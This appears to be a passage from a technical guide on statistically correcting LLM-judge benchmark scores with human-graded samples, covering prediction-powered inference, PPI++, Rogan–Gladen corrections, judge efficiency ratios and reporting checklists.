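In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining many machine predictions with a few human labels. For a benchmark, the judge grades all of one model's answers, and people grade a random sample of them. The difference between the human and judge scores on the sample determines how far to adjust the judge's overall score.

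Suppose the judge accepts 30% of all the answers. People then grade a random sample of 100 and mark 29 correct, while the judge accepts 31 of the same 100. The judge's figure for the sample is 2 percentage points too high, so the overall score is corrected from 30% to 28%.

A refinement, PPI++, also decides how much to rely on the judge. In Fiedler's notation, slightly simplified, the estimate is

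$$\hat\theta = h + \lambda\,(p - p_{\text{sample}})$$

where *h* is the people's score on the sample, $p_{\text{sample}}$ the judge's score on the sample and *p* its score on all the answers. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the calculation above, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the judge and returns 29%. PPI++ chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

For verdicts of correct or incorrect, the best $\lambda$ is close to the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of rejected answers that are correct. If the judge made three false accepts and one false reject in the sample, this difference is 28/31 − 1/69, or 0.89, and the estimate is 28.1%. Weighting the two groups by their real size, as in the tally, gives exactly the same result, so a researcher who corrects a score that way is already using a form of prediction-powered inference.

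Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much the judge adds. If people grade *n* of the *N* answers, the combined estimate is about as precise as human grades alone on

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

answers, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the people's. For 100 human grades and 1,000 verdicts:

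| $\rho^2$ | Equivalent number of human grades |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 122 |
| 0.4 | 156 |
| 0.6 | 217 |
| 0.8 (the tally) | 357 |

More verdicts from the same judge help only up to a point. Even unlimited verdicts would raise the last row only to 500. Arawjo advises using a judge only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and dropping the judge if $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human grades for each model, with 15 as the absolute minimum.

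The correction is needed even when the judge's agreement with people is high. In one of Arawjo's simulated cases, the judge's kappa with people was 0.81, yet tests on its raw verdicts found a difference where none existed about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. When agreement is perfect on a small sample, the correction treats the judge as perfect, so Arawjo suggests adding one imaginary false accept and one imaginary false reject, and stating this in the report.

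Prediction-powered inference requires human grades on a random sample of the same model's answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the basic version becomes biased if the human-graded set has a different share of correct answers from the set being scored. The Rogan–Gladen formula stays accurate then, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. It is the better choice for reusing old human grades to correct a new model's score, but only if a check on the new model's answers supports that assumption.

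### When a judge saves little human work

If people have to grade some answers anyway, they could estimate the score from those grades alone. Choi and colleagues, whose work on partial reviews also covered judges, calculated when this is the better option. With $\alpha = 1 - t$ for the false-accept rate among wrong answers, their efficiency ratio is

$$\eta = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,(s-\alpha)^2}{\left[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)} + (1-\theta)\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\right]^2}$$

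A ratio of 2 means that correcting a judge's score takes half as many human grades as estimating the score by hand with the same precision. A ratio below 1 means that correcting the judge's score takes more human grades than estimating it by hand.

Eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which made 56 pairs. The ratio of human grades needed without the judge to those needed with it was above 1 in only six pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. The highest ratio, 1.45, came from GPT-5.5 judging a small Llama model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its ratio was 0.25, so using it would take four times as many human grades as doing without it. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often.

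Choi and colleagues also calculated how much each human grade would have to cost before each of the six useful pairs saved money. This break-even price ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55. These figures favour the judge because they leave out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers to measure its error rates.

The judges in this study had no reference answers. The same formula gives a ratio of about 4.0 for the judge in the tally, so a good reference-based judge can save a lot of human work.

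Lee, Zeng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, the Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't beat human grading at any true score unless both are above about 85%. At 95%, it beats human grading for true scores between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but those judges were judging preferences, where agreement with people is usually lower.

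A poor ratio is less of a problem for PPI++, which can set $\lambda$ near zero and rely almost entirely on the human grades. But with very few human grades, its value of $\lambda$ is unreliable, and the estimate can be worse than one from the human grades alone.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

When people grade only a few answers, estimates of the judge's error rates can be implausible by chance. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by limiting the error rates to a range calculated from the human grades. Within that range, they look for the combination of true score and error rates that best explains both the human grades and the judge's other verdicts. The range is a 75% credible interval, which narrows as people grade more answers.

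They tested the method on two tasks, measuring how often a small model misclassified toxic comments and how often another model gave unsafe replies. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. A second version, which sets separate limits for answers on which the judge is more or less confident, reduced it by up to about 30%. These figures overstate the gain because the errors are squared. The typical error shrank by up to about 5% with the first version and 16% with the second. The gains were largest when there were few human grades.

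The limits introduce a small bias. If they exclude the judge's real error rates, more data won't remove the bias, and a method without limits eventually does better. Their proof of this covers fixed error rates rather than the ranges they used in practice. None of the tests involved checking answers against a reference, so the gains may differ for that task. For an ordinary benchmark, reviewing another 50 answers is simpler and may help more. If the error rates stay the same, going from 100 to 150 reviews cuts the typical sampling error by about 18%.

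### What to report

Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics. Both Arawjo and Fiedler publish checklists for reporting judge-based scores, which include the judge's exact version and prompt, how the researchers chose answers for human grading, the judge's error rates and an interval around the corrected score. Arawjo adds that the graded answers must not include any the researchers used to improve the judge's prompt, since that would make the judge look better than it is. Fiedler also wants researchers who compare models to report whether each model had its own review.

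Most of this fits in one paragraph. Here is an example based on the tally, with invented settings and repeat runs:

> The judge, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, compared 1,000 answers with the reference answers under version 3 of the grading rules, which the appendix prints in full. It ran at temperature 0 with a limit of 500 tokens per reply. Five runs on the same saved answers gave scores between 29.6% and 30.4%. On average, two runs gave different verdicts on the same answer 3.0% of the time (the flip rate), and every reply was readable. The published verdicts come from the first run. Two people who could not see the verdicts graded a random 50 of the 300 accepted answers and 50 of the 700 rejected ones. They had not used any of these answers to write the rules. They found 5 false accepts (10% of accepted answers, 95% interval 3.3% to 21.8%) and 1 false reject (2% of rejected answers, 0.1% to 10.6%).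 Weighted by the total numbers of accepted and rejected answers, these results give a sensitivity of 95.1% and a specificity of 95.8%. The raw score is 30.0% and the corrected score is 28.4%, with a 95% interval of 24.1% to 34.3% that includes uncertainty from the manual review and the choice of questions.
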